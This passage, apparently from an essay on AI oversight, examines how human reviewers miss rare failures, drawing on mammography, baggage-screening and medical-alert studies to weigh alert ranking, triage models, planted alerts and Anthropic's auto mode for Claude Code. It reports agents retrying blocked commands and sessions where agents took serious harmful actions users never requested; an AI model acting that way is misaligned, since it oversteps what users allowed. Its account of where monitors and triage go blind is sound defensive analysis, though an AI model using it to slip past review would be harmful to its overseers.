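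Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

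The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so motivation probably doesn't explain the result.

A kind of target can be very rare even when targets in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15% (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

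People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, since this feedback kept confirming that targets were scarce. Expertise made no detectable difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

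Inattention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets.

### Overridden medical alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsafe doses, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

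Overriding a false alarm is correct, so an override rate is not the same as a miss rate. Across the studies, expert reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. But all five studies that looked at adverse drug events found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

The lowest figure comes from alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 such alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who received fewer. The difference may reflect fatigue, but overriding alerts may also lead to more of them, because a doctor who overrides a warning and keeps prescribing the drug will probably trigger it again.

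Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, covering 1.27 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits had no detectable effect, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

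These are associations between clinicians' averages, and the clinicians with the most reminders may also have had the most complicated patients. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of care, because ignoring a repeated reminder may be sensible. Still, the results suggest that clinicians responded less to alerts when several appeared at once or when the alerts contained no new information. Being busy or having seen an alert before does not seem to fully explain this.

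A well-targeted alert can still work. After one hospital system began using an alert to interrupt clinicians prescribing antibiotics for sinusitis, the share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*.

### Volume, precision and rarity

High alert volume, low precision and rare failures usually occur together, but they call for different remedies. If the operator gave reviewers a random 50 of detector A's alerts each day, the reviewers could easily handle the volume. But precision would still be 0.8%, and they would see a real failure only once every two or three days.

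Alert volume affects AI oversight partly because twice as many alerts in the same hours leaves reviewers half the time for each. It is unknown how much recall they lose by hurrying. The clinicians were also treating patients while they handled alerts, so the 30% drop may not apply to people whose only job is to review.

Low precision probably has a similar effect in hospitals and in AI oversight, since anyone can learn that a warning is usually wrong. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitors, reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects. Some nurses turned the alarms off, much as programmers turn off permission prompts.

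How rare failures are for a reviewer depends on the ensemble's precision, the share of alerts that are real failures, rather than on the base rate in the traffic. Under the AND rule, that share is 22%, far more than the 2% to 5% of trials that contained targets in most low-prevalence experiments. With detector A alone, it is 0.8%, similar to the mammography study. Raising precision saves reviewers time and probably makes them more willing to call an alert real. But a particular kind of failure could still be rare among the alerts. If one flagged failure in 50 were a data leak, reviewers would see one leak in about 230 of the AND rule's alerts.

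The low-prevalence effect may not carry over to AI oversight at all, because reviewers mostly read text and judge whether an action was acceptable. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their definition of it, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious failure might likewise start to treat trivial ones as serious.

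### Ranking and grouping alerts

If reviewers become less careful during a shift, they should read the most important alerts first. Suppose they recognise 95% of failures in the first half of the AND rule's alerts and 70% in the second half. If the alerts were in random order, they would stop about 46 of the 56 failures. If ranking put 42 of the failures in the first half, they would stop about 50.

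Operators can rank alerts by the probability of failure, the harm it would do, or the product of the two. Poly and colleagues recommend prioritising alerts by potential harm. Direct evidence is limited, although Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which doctors inappropriately overrode alerts more often when noncritical alerts appeared at the same time.

Grouping related alerts into one case reduces repetition. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' data were repeats for the same patient within a year. An agent that retries a blocked command ten times could similarly produce ten alerts that need only one investigation.

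Reviewers may give a whole group of findings one verdict, even when it mixes real and false ones. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a security scanner on two websites built to teach people about vulnerabilities. The scanner reported 91 findings, 70 real and 21 false, and grouped them into about 30 alerts. All 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones, so a reviewer who dismissed any of those alerts would also have dismissed real vulnerabilities.

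Sun and colleagues then had language models decide what to discard:

| Verdicts given to | False findings removed, of 21 | Real findings kept, of 70 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole alerts, best setting | 9 | 45 |
| Single findings | 10 | 48 |
| Single findings, with more detailed instructions | 10 | 54 |

The improvement is small, and the gain from the detailed instructions could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The argument for separate verdicts doesn't depend on these numbers, because reviewers who judge findings individually can still give a whole group the same verdict, but they can also separate real findings from false ones, which a single group verdict doesn't allow. A second scanner grouped its findings differently, but 26 of its 27 false findings were still in groups that also contained real ones.

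Operators can get most of the benefit of both approaches by showing related alerts together, so that reviewers read the background once, and having reviewers record a separate verdict on each alert. One verdict is enough when the alerts are copies of the same event.

### Automatic triage and what it discards

Another model can check the alerts before people do. Claude Code's reasoning check, for example, removed about 95% of the quick filter's false alarms, but also 11% of its correct flags. Its output goes back to the agent, though, instead of to a reviewer.

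If a similar check had the same rates on detector A's 10,079 daily alerts, it would send 541 to reviewers, of which 71 would be failures. Reviewers who read a random 300 of those 541 would see about 39 failures. Without the check, a random 300 of A's alerts would contain two or three failures.

The check would discard nine real failures a day unseen, but it is hard to argue that triage makes oversight worse in this case, because without it reviewers would leave more than 77 of A's 80 flagged failures unread. The case for the check is weaker under the AND rule, which already fits the reviewers' capacity. The check would remove six of that rule's 56 failures, and reviewers would have to become at least 12% better at recognising the remaining 50 to make up for the loss.

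Triage also discards failures selectively. A random sample of alerts gives every kind of failure some chance of reaching a reviewer. A triage model may misclassify one kind every time and discard it, so the operator never learns that it exists. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the version with detailed instructions removed 10 false findings and 16 real ones. Thirteen of those 16 were SQL injections, attacks that insert commands into a database query. The model removed them because real and false cases produced very similar error messages. It kept every real finding in two of the other three categories.

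Overall figures can hide this kind of loss, so operators should measure triage separately for each kind of failure and have people read a random sample of the alerts it discards. This sample should turn up more failures than one of the same size from unflagged traffic, because one detector has already flagged every alert. In the example with detector A, about one in 1,070 discarded alerts would be a real failure, compared with about one in 23,000 actions that the AND rule lets through.

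### Planted alerts

An operator can have reviewers see failures more often by adding known ones to the queue. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Many countries require it, mainly to train screeners and check each one's performance.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

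The benefit was limited to the kind of target the experimenters planted. In a larger experiment, when every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain the result. An operator who planted only blatant data leaks might therefore make reviewers better at finding those leaks but not other failures.

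Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of tests of seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

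The case for planting alerts to measure reviewer recall is stronger. If reviewers in the running example used their 44 spare readings a day on planted alerts, five days would give 220 tests, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points. The planted alerts would have to resemble real ones. Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible, since none of their radiologists reported noticing an inserted scan.

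### Limits on reading and second readers

The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests limiting how many alerts one person reads in a session. With a limit of 50, the AND rule would need six reviewers a day. But 50 is just where Anthropic divided its data, and Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. Operators could use planted alerts to find out when their own reviewers start to miss more.

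Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

A second reader can catch failures the first one misses, but a second reading doubles the work, and experiments disagree on whether it reduces the effect. With 300 readings a day, two people could both read the same 150 of the AND rule's 256 alerts. Even if their errors were independent, this would stop more failures than reading every alert once only if each reader recognised fewer than 29% of failures. Second readings therefore make more sense for a small set of alerts about the most harmful failures.

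### Replacing prompts with automatic blocking

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to reduce approval fatigue by not asking for approval of most actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent evidence on prompt injection.

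Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model to grade the harm and leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

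Whether automatic blocking is an improvement depends on the reviewer it replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. To do better than auto mode on overeager actions like the 52 Anthropic tested, a person would have to recognise more than about 83% of them.

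After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The sessions with the most blocked actions are therefore left to users who may approve almost everything. But by then users know that auto mode has blocked actions, a warning that the testers in the experiment did not have.
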